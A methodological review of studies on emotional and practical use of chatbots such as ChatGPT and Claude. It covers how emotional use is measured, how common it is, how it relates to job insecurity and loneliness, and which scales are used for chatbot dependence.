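To save computing, the team applied a detailed classifier only if a related broad one had already come back positive. Otherwise they recorded the cue as absent. This was sensible for screening millions of practical conversations, but it biases the measure. If a man talks about football with a chatbot every evening and tells it that it is a great friend, his affection doesn't count unless something he writes also suggests loneliness, vulnerability or one of the other three themes. The procedure will therefore tend to exclude contented companionship more often than unhappy companionship. Any link then found between socio-emotional conversations and distress is partly a result of this procedure.

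The same problem affects problematic use, one of the five broad themes. Classifier scores can describe how people talk to chatbots, but they are a poor test of whether socio-emotional use goes with problematic use, because they already include signs of problematic use. One cue, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, includes frustration when it fails to serve the user's purpose. A programmer frustrated by an outage just before a deadline could fit that description. Eight of the twenty detailed classifiers also depend at least partly on the chatbot's words, so a change in its personality can raise a user's score even if the user hasn't changed.

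Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect real differences in use. In the accompanying randomized trial, participants told to hold personal conversations triggered more of the classifiers than those assigned practical topics. Among about 400 ChatGPT users who also answered a survey, those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with signs of affection and support-seeking. But the classifiers are not precise enough to trust on any one conversation, and Phang and colleagues treat the results as descriptive statistics.

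#### How concentrated emotional use is

Their best-known finding is that a small number of people account for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. Most users triggered most of the classifiers in very few conversations, often fewer than 1%. The cues appeared regularly among the top tenth of users, and in more than half of the conversations of a few people.

This finding comes from about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, so it does not show that a tenth of all ChatGPT users have an emotional relationship with it. The researchers took the 1,000 accounts that sent the most messages in that mode on a given day, added the accounts that newly entered the top 1,000 each day, and then kept only people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. These users triggered every classifier more often than a random sample of people who used the same mode. Voice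 use also differs from text use. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most cues were between three and ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, assigning people to voice did not clearly make their own messages more emotional, which suggests that people who want this sort of conversation choose to speak.

The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for signs of loneliness. More than a tenth of these heavy users could therefore be in the top tenth for at least one classifier.

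Even so, if most of the heaviest voice users rarely show emotional cues, most ordinary users are unlikely to show them often. Because the cues are concentrated in a small group, an average over all users can hide a serious problem. For example, if 2% of people became much lonelier and everyone else stayed the same, the average would barely change.

Researchers can use logs to track the same person for months, which a one-time survey doesn't allow. For most heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional cues stayed level or became rarer, but for a minority they became more common. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these users' lives caused the increase, because the company's records don't include events such as divorce or job loss. The records also don't include job insecurity unless a user mentions it.

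#### Advice in the logs of Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by the need behind them. It defined an "affective" conversation as a personal exchange that someone has for emotional or psychological reasons, such as seeking counseling, coaching, advice about other people, companionship or romantic role-play. The researchers first removed requests to write stories and other content, and they kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of a sample of 4,459,238, according to the appendix. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, so at most about one in six affective conversations was the kind people have in mind when they worry about chatbot friends.

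Most of the rest was coaching and advice about other people, and much of this could equally be classed as functional. Some coaching conversations were about job-search strategies, and in some counseling conversations mental health professionals were using Claude to draft clinical documents, which is clearly functional. Anthropic also found that a cluster labeled as companionship included people sorting out real relationships, and reports that human checkers had trouble with the categories too.

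Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has newer figures, but it measured how often people ask what they should do in their own lives, not emotional use. The researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. About 6% of these were requests for personal guidance. Health and careers accounted for more than half of the requests, and relationships for 12%, or roughly 0.7% of all the conversations. Because the two studies measured different things, the rise from 2.9% to 6% is not evidence that emotional use doubled in a year. Someone who asks whether to refinance a mortgage is seeking personal guidance, but Wang and colleagues' students would probably have reported that as functional support.

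OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, divides messages another way, into asking, doing and expressing. Asking means wanting information, doing means wanting a task done, and expressing means stating views or feelings without wanting either. These categories do not match the distinction between functional and socio-emotional use. "Do you think he ever loved me?" counts as asking, although it is about feelings, and "Ha, good one" counts as expressing even when it is a reply to a recipe. OpenAI (2026) also leaves out anyone who has refused to let the company train its models on their conversations. People with intimate secrets in their chats may well be more likely to refuse.

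Independent researchers usually have to ask users to donate their logs, and donors are unusual too. In the Character.AI study, single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, with other measured characteristics held equal. People who disclosed more about themselves and people with lower well-being were also more likely to donate, but choosing companionship as one's main use made no difference. Fiction can also be mislabeled as a real request for support. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* lists under emotional and social support a conversation in which the user seeks courage from "a wise and experienced being" to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, which was probably a fantasy adventure.

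### Why the two uses correlate among employees and not among students

Functional and socio-emotional use had a partial correlation of 0.05 among the 222 students Wang and colleagues studied, and a correlation of 0.54 among the employees Chen and colleagues studied. Chance can't explain this difference, because with 222 students, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value between about −0.08 and 0.18. The difference must come from the questions asked or the people studied.

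Measurement noise explains some of the difference, since the students answered only one question about each use. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If single questions have a reliability of 0.50 and the employees' scales have the reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.83 worked out above, then two uses that correlate at 0.54 on the scales would correlate at about 0.33 on single questions. That is still well above the students' correlation of 0.05.

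People's habits in answering questionnaires probably raise the employees' figure. Some people agree with almost anything, and others stick to the middle of the scale. Averaging several questions reduces random noise but keeps these habits, because they affect every question in the same direction. If they made up a fifth of the variation in both scales, they would produce a correlation of 0.20 between two unrelated uses. The uses would then need to correlate at only about 0.43 to give the 0.54 that Chen and colleagues found. Habits can't be the whole explanation, because then the answers to all nine questions would have followed the same pattern and the merged model would have fitted well.

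The wording of the questions also matters. Wang and colleagues' socio-emotional question mentions romance, which most students won't want from a chatbot, however much they use one for essays. "Emotional support" is easier to admit to, and at work it can come from the task itself. An employee who asks a chatbot to rewrite a report that her manager harshly criticized may get encouragement along with the new draft, so she could truthfully report both kinds of support.

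Then there is restricted range: the students' functional use varied little (a standard deviation of 0.86 around an average of 5.12), which weakens any correlation with it. The standard correction for this is

r′ = *u* × *r* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation in the restricted group, *u* is how many times wider the spread would be in a more varied group, and r′ is the correlation to expect there. Doubling the spread raises 0.05 to just 0.10. To reach 0.54 the spread would have to be about 13 times as wide, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, where the standard deviation can't be much more than 3. Starting from 0.18, the top of the range that chance allows, doubling the spread gives 0.34.

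The formula understates the effect of restricted range here because it assumes that the same straight line continues outside the group. It doesn't continue to people who don't use chatbots, because they have to score low on both uses. Wang and colleagues excluded 16 people who had not used a chatbot in the past month. If all 16 would have answered "never" to both questions, including them would raise the correlation from 0.05 to about 0.21, ignoring the small adjustment for sex and age, even though they would make up only 7% of the enlarged sample. A workforce is likely to include more people who hardly use chatbots than a university does. A correlation between the two uses can therefore come largely from the difference between people who use chatbots and people who don't, even if the two uses are only weakly related among users.

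That last explanation, together with the noise in single questions and the milder wording, seems to me the most convincing account of the gap, but we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

 

When the two uses correlate at 0.54, a link between one of them and some outcome can easily be a by-product of the other, which can't happen where they are nearly independent, as among the students. Suppose emotional support correlates at 0.30 with problematic use and instrumental support has no connection of its own. Instrumental support will still correlate with problematic use at 0.54 × 0.30, or about 0.16, because the same people tend to get both. Researchers can deal with this by putting both uses into one regression. A correlation of 0.54 is low enough for that to work, since it makes the margin of error on each coefficient only about 19% wider than if the uses were unrelated,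 and a somewhat larger sample can make up for that.

### How common socio-emotional use is

Prevalence figures differ mostly because they count different things:

| What researchers counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent functional use, students in China | People | 82.5% |
| Frequent socio-emotional use, same students | People | 6.8% |
| Any socio-emotional use ever, 2026 surveys | Chatbot users | About a third |
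| Affective conversations with Claude, 2025 | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Companionship and role-play with Claude, 2025 | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
| Relationships and personal reflection on ChatGPT, 2025 | Messages | 1.9% |
| Personal guidance from Claude, 2026 | Conversations from different users | About 6% |

The share of students counted as users can depend heavily on the cut-off. Wang and colleagues report that 6.8% of students (15 people) frequently used chatbots for socio-emotional support. But the average answer to the same question was 2.22, with a standard deviation of 1.32, so at least 45% of the students must have answered 2 or more, where 1 meant "never used". If fewer had, they would have needed higher scores to produce that average, and the standard deviation would have been larger.

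The ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's own 2025 study. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were for games and role-play. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small" and contrasted it with research that had found therapy to be one of the main uses of chatbots. At 2.5 billion messages a day, though, 1.9% is about 48 million messages daily.

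The Nightly describes the same 1.9% as a share of conversations rather than messages, which would be a different measure. A 60-message conversation about a divorce counts 60 times when messages are counted but only once when conversations are, while a request for a synonym counts about the same either way. If emotional conversations run longer than practical ones, they will make up a larger share of messages than of conversations.

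Shares of conversations and shares of people are even harder to compare, but they contradict each other less than they seem to. A third of users can have had an affective conversation even if only about 3% of conversations are affective. Suppose every conversation had a 2.9% chance of being affective, regardless of the user. The chance that a person had no affective conversations in *n* conversations would be 0.971 to the power of *n*. That is 66% for 14 conversations, so about a third of people would have had at least one. Many users have 14 conversations within a week or two. Emotional use is actually concentrated in fewer people, so it would take longer to reach a third.

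None of these figures is the true prevalence of socio-emotional use. The claim about two patterns depends most on people who often turn to a chatbot for company or comfort, and they are hard to study with any of the three methods. A survey of 222 students includes about 15 of them, too few to say much about how they differ from one another. The companies' logs include many more, but not their answers to questions about work, loneliness and loss of control, which would show how they are doing.

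## Functional use and job insecurity

The usual reason for expecting functional use to go with job insecurity is that an employee who has a chatbot write half of a report sees that it can do some of her work. Psychologists call the process threat appraisal, in which a person judges whether something endangers what they care about. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* argues that generative AI endangers both the job itself and "professional uniqueness", the value employees have because of knowledge and experience that others lack.

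### The study of Beijing employees

Wang and colleagues cite only one study to support the link with job insecurity. In that study, Chen, Xue, Li and Luo surveyed 495 employees of six technology companies in Beijing, using three questionnaires two weeks apart. They measured each of their main variables once: instrumental support from AI, emotional support from AI, job insecurity, and knowledge hiding, which means withholding something a colleague has asked to know. They theorized that employees who see AI as a threat feel less secure, and that insecure employees guard what they know because it makes them harder to replace.

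Employees who got more instrumental support from AI, meaning help with tasks, felt slightly more job insecurity (coefficient 0.10), while those who got more emotional support felt slightly less (−0.09), with each type of support adjusted for the other. This fits the claim about two patterns, and few studies have data on both uses from the same people.

Chen and colleagues found the link between emotional support and job insecurity only among women. They also tested for an interaction, meaning that the link between one kind of support and insecurity depends on how much of the other kind an employee gets. In a model with an interaction, the coefficient for instrumental support describes employees at one level of emotional support, usually the average, and may be wrong for those who confide in AI a lot or never.

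### Why the link is missing from the plain correlation

The plain correlation between instrumental support and job insecurity was 0.01. Employees who got a lot of help from AI with their tasks were, on the whole, no more worried about their jobs than anyone else. The link appears only in the regression, and the published correlations show how it gets there. With two predictors, the standardized coefficient of the first is

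β(1) = (r(1) − r(2) × r(12)) / (1 − r(12)²)

where r(1) and r(2) are the correlations of the two predictors with the outcome, and r(12) is their correlation with each other. Emotional support correlated at −0.10 with job insecurity and at 0.54 with instrumental support. For instrumental support the formula gives (0.01 + 0.054) / 0.708, or about 0.09. For emotional support it gives (−0.10 − 0.005) / 0.708, or about −0.15.

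| Kind of support from AI | Plain correlation with job insecurity | Coefficient recalculated from the correlations | Published coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Emotional | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.09 |

Statisticians call this suppression. Employees who get a lot of help with tasks also tend to get a lot of emotional support, and employees with a lot of emotional support feel a little more secure in their jobs. Together, these tendencies contribute 0.54 × −0.15, or −0.08, to the plain correlation between instrumental support and job insecurity. Adding that to the 0.09 leaves a correlation of 0.01.

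A finding that depends on suppression can still be true. The most sensible version of the claim compares people who use a chatbot equally for company or comfort, as the regression does. But the finding is easy to misread, because the heaviest functional users in one of these companies would be no more insecure about their jobs than their colleagues.

The coefficient of 0.09 is also imprecise. With 495 people and only these two predictors, its margin of error is about ±0.10, and chance alone would produce a value at least as far from zero as 0.09 about one time in eleven. If the published coefficient is more statistically reliable than this, the control variables must be the reason. The two kinds of support together account for only 1.6% of the variation in job insecurity.

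The difference between the two plain correlations is better supported. In a sample of this size, with two uses that correlate at 0.54, a gap of more than about 0.08 is unlikely to be chance. The gap here is 0.11, so the two uses do relate differently to job insecurity. But the gap exists because employees who got emotional support from AI felt more secure, while task support had no visible link to job insecurity. "Functional use goes with job insecurity" therefore describes this pattern poorly.

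#### What the control variables may do

The published coefficients also hold control variables constant. This seems to matter little for instrumental support, since accounting for emotional support alone produces 0.09 of the 0.10. The emotional support coefficient is harder to explain, because the published figure is closer to zero than the recalculated one. If the scales had different spreads, the difference could be due to units alone. If the published figures are standardized, emotional support would cancel only about 0.05 (0.54 × 0.09) of the 0.10. The plain correlation would then be 0.05, so the controls would have to account for the remaining drop to 0.01. That could happen if, for example, younger employees use AI for more of their tasks and also worry less about their jobs.

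#### How holding emotional support constant could create the link

The regression assumes that job insecurity doesn't affect how much emotional support employees get from AI. But an employee who fears dismissal might well avoid telling an AI system at work about her panic attacks. If so, holding emotional support constant could create a link between functional use and insecurity where none exists.

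Suppose that heavy functional users usually confide in AI too, but that insecure employees confide less. When a heavy functional user confides little, insecurity is then one of the likelier reasons. Among employees who confide equally little, heavy functional users will therefore be more insecure on average, even if using AI for tasks makes nobody insecure. If the plain correlation between functional use and insecurity were exactly zero, the formula would still give 0.08. So most of the coefficient could arise this way, and the correlations alone can't rule it out.

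If emotional support has no link with insecurity among men, holding it constant should leave their coefficient for instrumental support about the same as their plain correlation. Suppression would then occur only among the women in the sample.

### Knowledge hiding

In the last step of Chen and colleagues' theory, job insecurity leads employees to hide knowledge from their colleagues. Instrumental support is associated with more hiding through insecurity, and emotional support with less. The model also has a direct path from each kind of support to knowledge hiding, which covers every route that doesn't pass through insecurity. Adding the direct and indirect paths gives totals of about −0.10 for instrumental support and about +0.09 for emotional support. Overall, employees who got more help with tasks hid less knowledge and those who got more emotional support hid more, the reverse of the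 pattern through insecurity.

This is possible because an indirect path is the product of two coefficients and so tends to be small. If insecurity had a coefficient of 0.3 on knowledge hiding, the path from instrumental support through insecurity would be 0.10 × 0.3, or 0.03, and a direct path of −0.13 would easily outweigh it. The direct path might be negative because people who finish early with AI's help have more time for colleagues' questions, and because people gain little by hiding something a colleague could quickly get from a chatbot. On these figures, a company that restricted AI help with tasks to reduce knowledge hiding might increase it instead.

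Research on job performance shows a similar pattern. *Opportunity or threat?* (Song, Zeng and Su, 2026), a meta-analysis, combined 106 samples totalling 54,726 people. Working with AI was linked to lower effectiveness through job insecurity and to higher effectiveness through trust in AI, and the link through trust was stronger. A negative link through job insecurity therefore does not necessarily mean that effectiveness is lower overall.

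### Surveys in which frequent users feel safer

In two large surveys, frequent AI users were less worried about their job security than people who used AI less or not at all. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* reports a YouGov survey of 1,061 people in March 2025. Among frequent users of generative AI, 50% saw it as an opportunity for jobs and 18% saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 17% and 49% of non-users. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, surveys more than 39,000 workers in 36 markets each year. It found that the more often workers used AI, the more likely they were to say with confidence that their jobs were safe from elimination, although young workers were less optimistic even if they used AI frequently.

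These comparisons mix people in very different jobs. In the Exeter survey, 41% of professionals and managers saw AI as an opportunity, compared with 25% of people in administrative, sales or service roles, and professionals and managers also used it most at work. ADP's *Nearly half of UK workers now use AI at least weekly* reports that 27% of British knowledge workers, but only 6% of those who do repetitive tasks, strongly agreed that AI would benefit their role. Frequent users are therefore more likely to have professional or managerial jobs than routine ones. Age matters too, since 89% of the over-65s in the Exeter survey were non-users, and many of them presumably had no job to lose.

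### Surveys in which frequent users are more afraid

American surveys that ask specifically about losing a job to AI mostly find that AI users worry more than non-users. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 25% among people who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. Part of the gap comes from the larger share of non-users who put the risk below 5% (53%, compared with 40% of users).

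That comparison also mixes different kinds of jobs, since many non-users do manual work that a chatbot can't take over. Comparing users with each other is more useful. Hartley and colleagues found that among users in the same broad occupation and of the same gender, race, age and education, each additional ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher. Ten hours is a big difference, since the typical user spent five hours a week with AI.

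The strength of this link can be compared with the one in Beijing. A partial correlation can be recovered from a regression's test statistic *t* and its degrees of freedom df:

r = *t* / √(*t*² + df)

Here *t* is 9.33, and about 7,500 of the respondents used AI at work. The partial correlation is about 0.11 if all of them answered and 0.13 if only 5,000 did. This is close to Chen and colleagues' coefficient of 0.10, but it comes from a much larger sample and doesn't depend on holding emotional support constant. It is the best evidence that functional use is associated with job insecurity, though the association is weak and accounts for less than 2% of the variation in fear.

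Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, analyzed four waves of Gallup's panel survey of American workers, from 2023 to early 2026. Those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. This ratio is large partly because few workers were very worried. In most waves, only 3% to 4% of all workers thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job, and the gap between frequent and infrequent users never exceeded 6.7 percentage points. Makridis (2026), in *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, also counts workers who answered "somewhat likely" and estimates a gap of 3 to 12.9 points, depending on the model's control variables.

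#### Why the surveys disagree

Differences between occupations can't be the whole explanation, because the American surveys find more fear among users even before they adjust for occupation. Differences between the survey questions probably matter as much. Asking whether AI is a threat or an opportunity has people weigh good prospects against bad ones, while asking how likely they are to lose a job to AI covers only the bad ones. A translator who uses AI all day might put her chance of losing her job to it at one in four and still call it an opportunity, because she expects to earn more in the meantime or to find something better.

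ADP asked whether a job is safe from elimination, which can happen for many reasons besides AI. Someone who is doing well at work may feel safe overall and also believe that if she does lose her job, it will be because of AI. This complicates the claim about two patterns, because job insecurity ordinarily covers losing a job for any reason, while the studies with the clearest positive links measured the fear of losing it to AI.

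Question wording may also explain the strongest correlation. In *The impact of generative AI use on employees’ psychological distress*, Liu, Li and Li (2026) surveyed 424 employees of 20 organizations in Kunming, in southwestern China, and found a correlation of 0.279 between using generative AI for work and job insecurity. This differs from the 0.01 in Beijing by more than chance can explain. But one of their insecurity questions was whether introducing generative AI "may make my job insecure", and employees whose company has no such tools have less reason to agree. They also asked everything in one questionnaire and left out control variables to keep the model simple.

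Some of Liu and colleagues' other correlations suggest that people's answering habits raised the figure. Employees who were confident in their ability to judge information reported more job insecurity (0.304), although Liu and colleagues considered this skill protective. Skilled employees may understand the threat better, but a tendency to agree with statements would produce the same result. Holding information skills constant lowers the correlation between AI use and insecurity from 0.28 to 0.18. They also found that the link was weaker among skilled employees (a coefficient of 0.14, against 0.32 among the less skilled). This finding is more informative because a general habit of agreeing doesn't obviously produce it.

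### Which tasks go with fear

Functional use covers many activities, and they don't all go with job insecurity. Hartley and colleagues split the workers who used AI into a more fearful and a less fearful half and compared what they used it for. These are some of the tasks with the largest differences:

| Task | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
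| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Assuming the two halves were the same size, 57% of the people who used AI for programming were in the more fearful half, compared with 41% of those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people worry when they see AI do something central to their occupation, and feel helped when it speeds up their drafts. For most people, writing is a chore secondary to their main work, though copywriters are an exception.

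That reading is plausible, but the comparison doesn't control for occupation. Programmers may be more fearful than nurses for reasons unrelated to their own use of AI, such as reading about layoffs in their industry. A better test would compare programmers who have AI write their code with programmers who use it only for emails.

The table offers only mixed support for the idea that epistemic use is less threatening than instrumental use. Using AI for learning strategies is associated with less fear, but so is using it to write, which is usually instrumental. How central the task is to someone's job may matter more than whether they wanted knowledge or a finished product. Adding up all functional use in a questionnaire will hide this difference, and could easily produce a correlation near zero in a company where half the staff use AI for their core work and half for their emails.

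### What the employer does

Some job insecurity is associated with an employer's adoption of AI, whether or not the worker uses it. Gallup found that 18% of American employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, rising to 23% in organizations that had adopted AI. *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development* (Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski, 2025) reports early results from a survey of IT workers, 97% of whom used generative AI. Their concern about job security correlated at 0.549 with how far their organizations had adopted it. Because nearly all of them used generative AI, use alone could explain little of the difference in their concern.

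Managers also seem to affect how workers interpret their own use. In Makridis's analysis, the link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave the highest rating for being treated with respect than among those who gave a lower one, and this held when he compared the same workers at different times. The difference is about as large as the whole link in his most heavily controlled model of respect (6 points), so frequent use may not be linked to fear at all among workers who feel respected. Good management made little difference to fear among infrequent users.

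If so, functional use has no fixed connection with job insecurity. Two analysts can use the same chatbot for ten hours a week, but the one whose manager has said the team will take on more clients has less reason to worry about losing their job than the one whose manager has said nothing about the team's future.

### Whether use or insecurity comes first

Chen and colleagues spread their questionnaires over a month, which keeps one bad day from affecting all of a person's answers. But they measured job insecurity only once, so they couldn't control for earlier insecurity. An engineer might hear rumors of layoffs in January and start using AI for everything in February to look productive. If she then reported heavy AI use and insecurity in successive questionnaires, her answers would count as evidence that use leads to insecurity, even though her insecurity came first. To rule this out, researchers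 would have to measure insecurity at the start as well and see whether it rises more among people who use AI more.

Insecure employees have a reason to behave like the engineer. Hartley and colleagues note that companies increasingly consider employees' adoption of AI in annual performance reviews. Someone who expects a bad review can at least make sure their AI usage figures look good.

Direct evidence for this reverse direction is thin. *Career-related psychological cognitions and career exploration behavior among Chinese college students* treats insecurity about one's career as a possible cause of generative AI use. The researchers expected insecure students to use it less, but found a positive correlation of 0.095, which fell to zero once they controlled for students' confidence about their careers and how useful they thought AI was. Insecurity could still have an effect, because if worried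 students come to see AI as useful and use it for that reason, controlling for usefulness removes that effect. But even 0.095 is tiny, and students worried about a first job are quite different from employees worried about losing their jobs.

A third possibility is that something else causes both the use and the fear. For example, a company that needs to cut costs may push its staff to use AI and also give them reason to worry about their jobs. Because of this problem, Hartley and colleagues' study of layoffs compares occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, scored from job descriptions, rather than by how much workers actually use AI. They found no statistically significant fall in job postings or rise in layoffs in the more exposed occupations, using postings data up to February 2025 and employment data up to November 2025. When they switched to a score based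 largely on observed AI use, job postings did fall significantly, by 11% for every ten-point rise in predicted adoption. They distrust this result because companies may adopt AI fastest where they are already cutting labor costs.

The same objection applies to their own finding about fear, which compares people by how many hours they actually use AI. They explain the finding by suggesting that workers learn from experience what the technology can do. This fits the lack of measurable layoffs, which would leave workers with little else to base their fear on. But people in the same broad occupation can work for very different employers, and someone at a struggling company may both use AI more and have more reason to fear losing their job.

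Makridis's panel partly solves this problem by following the same people over time. Comparing workers with themselves removes lasting differences, such as a gloomy temperament, but not other changes that coincide with AI adoption. For example, a new chief executive might buy AI licenses in the spring and announce a reorganization in the summer. An experiment could settle the question if a company introducing AI in stages randomly chose which teams got it first and asked everyone about job insecurity before and after.

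### Functional use and loneliness

Several studies of AI at work have found that people who use it for tasks are lonelier. The usual explanation is that they ask a chatbot questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, and so miss the conversation that would have followed. These findings complicate the claim about two patterns, which implies that functional users worry about work while socio-emotional users have more personal troubles.

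*No person is an island* reports four studies of 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia. The more employees interacted with AI for work, the lonelier they felt and the more they wanted company. Wanting company could lead them to help their coworkers more, while loneliness was associated with insomnia and drinking after work. The results generally supported the researchers' prediction that both reactions would be stronger in people who worry a lot about whether others will accept them. Because one of the studies was a field experiment, this is better evidence of an effect than any available on job insecurity.

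In Kunming, using generative AI for work correlated slightly more with workplace loneliness (0.292) than with job insecurity (0.279). People who reported more loneliness also tended to report more job insecurity (0.519). These correlations give no evidence that functional use is linked to job insecurity in particular.

The link is weaker in the largest study. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, used a US Census Bureau survey of 6,238 employed adults, who ticked which of 11 kinds of task they had used AI for at work. Of those who used AI at work, 28.0% felt lonely at least sometimes, compared with 24.8% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each standard deviation in the number of tasks, or nearly three more kinds of task, the share of lonely people was 1.04 times as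 high before any adjustment and 1.13 times as high after adjusting for background, income, occupation and working from home.

This is another case of suppression. People who used AI at work were richer and more often married than those who didn't, and rich and married people were less lonely, which hid most of the link between AI use and loneliness. After adjusting for income and marital status, using AI for three more kinds of task would raise the share who are lonely from about 26% to 30%. The same workers were also slightly more satisfied with their lives, which does not fit easily with the idea that AI is cutting them off from everyone. The survey's definition of AI included voice recognition and other machine learning, so some of these workers may not have used a chatbot at all.

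Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bather and colleagues asked how much people also confided in AI, so emotional use could explain the link with loneliness. Lonely employees may seek comfort from the same chatbot they use to write reports.

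## Dependence and problematic use, and how they differ from frequent use

Frequent use means using a chatbot for many hours or on many days, which a company can measure from its logs. Reliance means counting on the chatbot for something, such as when a translator trusts it to catch her spelling mistakes. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to give up, whether or not it does harm. Problematic use is hard to control and damages other parts of life, such as work, sleep or friendships.

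A programmer who works with a chatbot all day is a frequent user. She relies on it but isn't dependent on it if she can write the code herself, a little more slowly, when the service goes down. A man who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every night and can't sleep otherwise is dependent on it, although he uses it for little more than an hour a week. This may do him no more harm than a bedtime radio program. His use becomes problematic if it disrupts the rest of his life, for example if he stops visiting his sister because her house has no signal.

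Use can also be problematic without dependence. A student might open a role-play site intending to spend five minutes there, stay until three in the morning and sleep through her lectures, yet go camping for a week without thinking about it.

Researchers use these terms in conflicting ways. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, defines problematic use by impairment or distress, and dependence by frequent use and a felt need, which may not involve loss of control or clear impairment. These definitions are close to the ones above. But Vasiliu also arranges the terms in a pyramid of severity, with problematic use at the bottom, then dependence, then addiction, and each level includes the one below. In the pyramid, the man with the bedtime habit can't be dependent unless his use is already problematic, which contradicts Vasiliu's definition of dependence.

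Researchers also disagree about whether a person can be dependent on a chatbot for tasks. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, sorted 119 articles into five categories and put each article in only one. They reserved "AI dependence" (36 articles) for emotional and relational patterns of use, and put articles about handing over one's thinking under "cognitive overreliance" (15 articles). If dependence is emotional by definition, we learn nothing from finding that it is associated with socio-emotional use. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and treated cognitive overreliance and emotional dependence as two dimensions that can occur together. Their approach does not settle the question by definition, so it is better for testing the claim about two patterns.

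### The questionnaires

Most questionnaires on dependence and problematic use borrow from older ones about gaming, social media or smartphones. These are some of the main ones:

| Questionnaire | Number of questions | What they mainly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Signs of addiction, adapted from criteria for gaming disorder |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI Scale | 6 | Signs of addiction, adapted from a social media scale |
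| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, withdrawal and negative consequences |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Finding information, doing tasks and intensity of use |
| Dependence on AI Scale | 5 | Vulnerability, image, validation and fear of becoming obsolete |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Decisions and tasks (6), company and closeness (6) |

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale covers preoccupation, withdrawal (feeling bad without the chatbot), tolerance (needing more of it), loss of control, conflict with other parts of life and use to change one's mood. People answer each of its 11 items from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), so totals run from 11 to 44. Vasiliu gives the range as 11 to 55, which would require five possible answers. With that range, someone who chose 3 every time and scored 33 would appear to be halfway up the scale, when they are actually two-thirds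 of the way up.

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale mostly covers using chatbots for tasks, and it gives a single score. The programmer might well score higher on it than the man with the bedtime habit, even though the man is the one who can't do without his chatbot.

Researchers in Peru designed the Dependence on AI Scale for university students, and scores run from 5 to 25, according to *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*. Dagnino and colleagues list its five components, one of which is fear of personal obsolescence. For a worker, that fear is close to the fear of losing her job, so a correlation between this scale and job insecurity might only reflect the same fear measured twice.

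Some questionnaires focus on one kind of dependence. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, a study of 1,622 young people, used five questions about emotional dependence, adapted from scales about dependence on other people and rapport with robots. Other questionnaires mix several kinds. Dagnino and colleagues describe a scale that includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first item is about control, the second is about a bond, and the third could just mean that the person finds ChatGPT good for this task. A total score doesn't show which of these applies to a person.

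Dagnino and colleagues also compared what each study was meant to examine with what its questions covered. Of the six studies they classed as being about emotional dependence, four used addiction-style questions, and only one used questions mainly about emotional dependence. A finding reported as emotional dependence may therefore be based on questions about compulsive use.

*Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a critical review, reports reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.92 for widely used scales but finds that they measure "overlapping but non-identical targets". A scale can be highly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) point out that people who use chatbots intensively to save time and people who use them to cope with loneliness may get similar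 scores for problematic use.

### How the LLM-D12 came about

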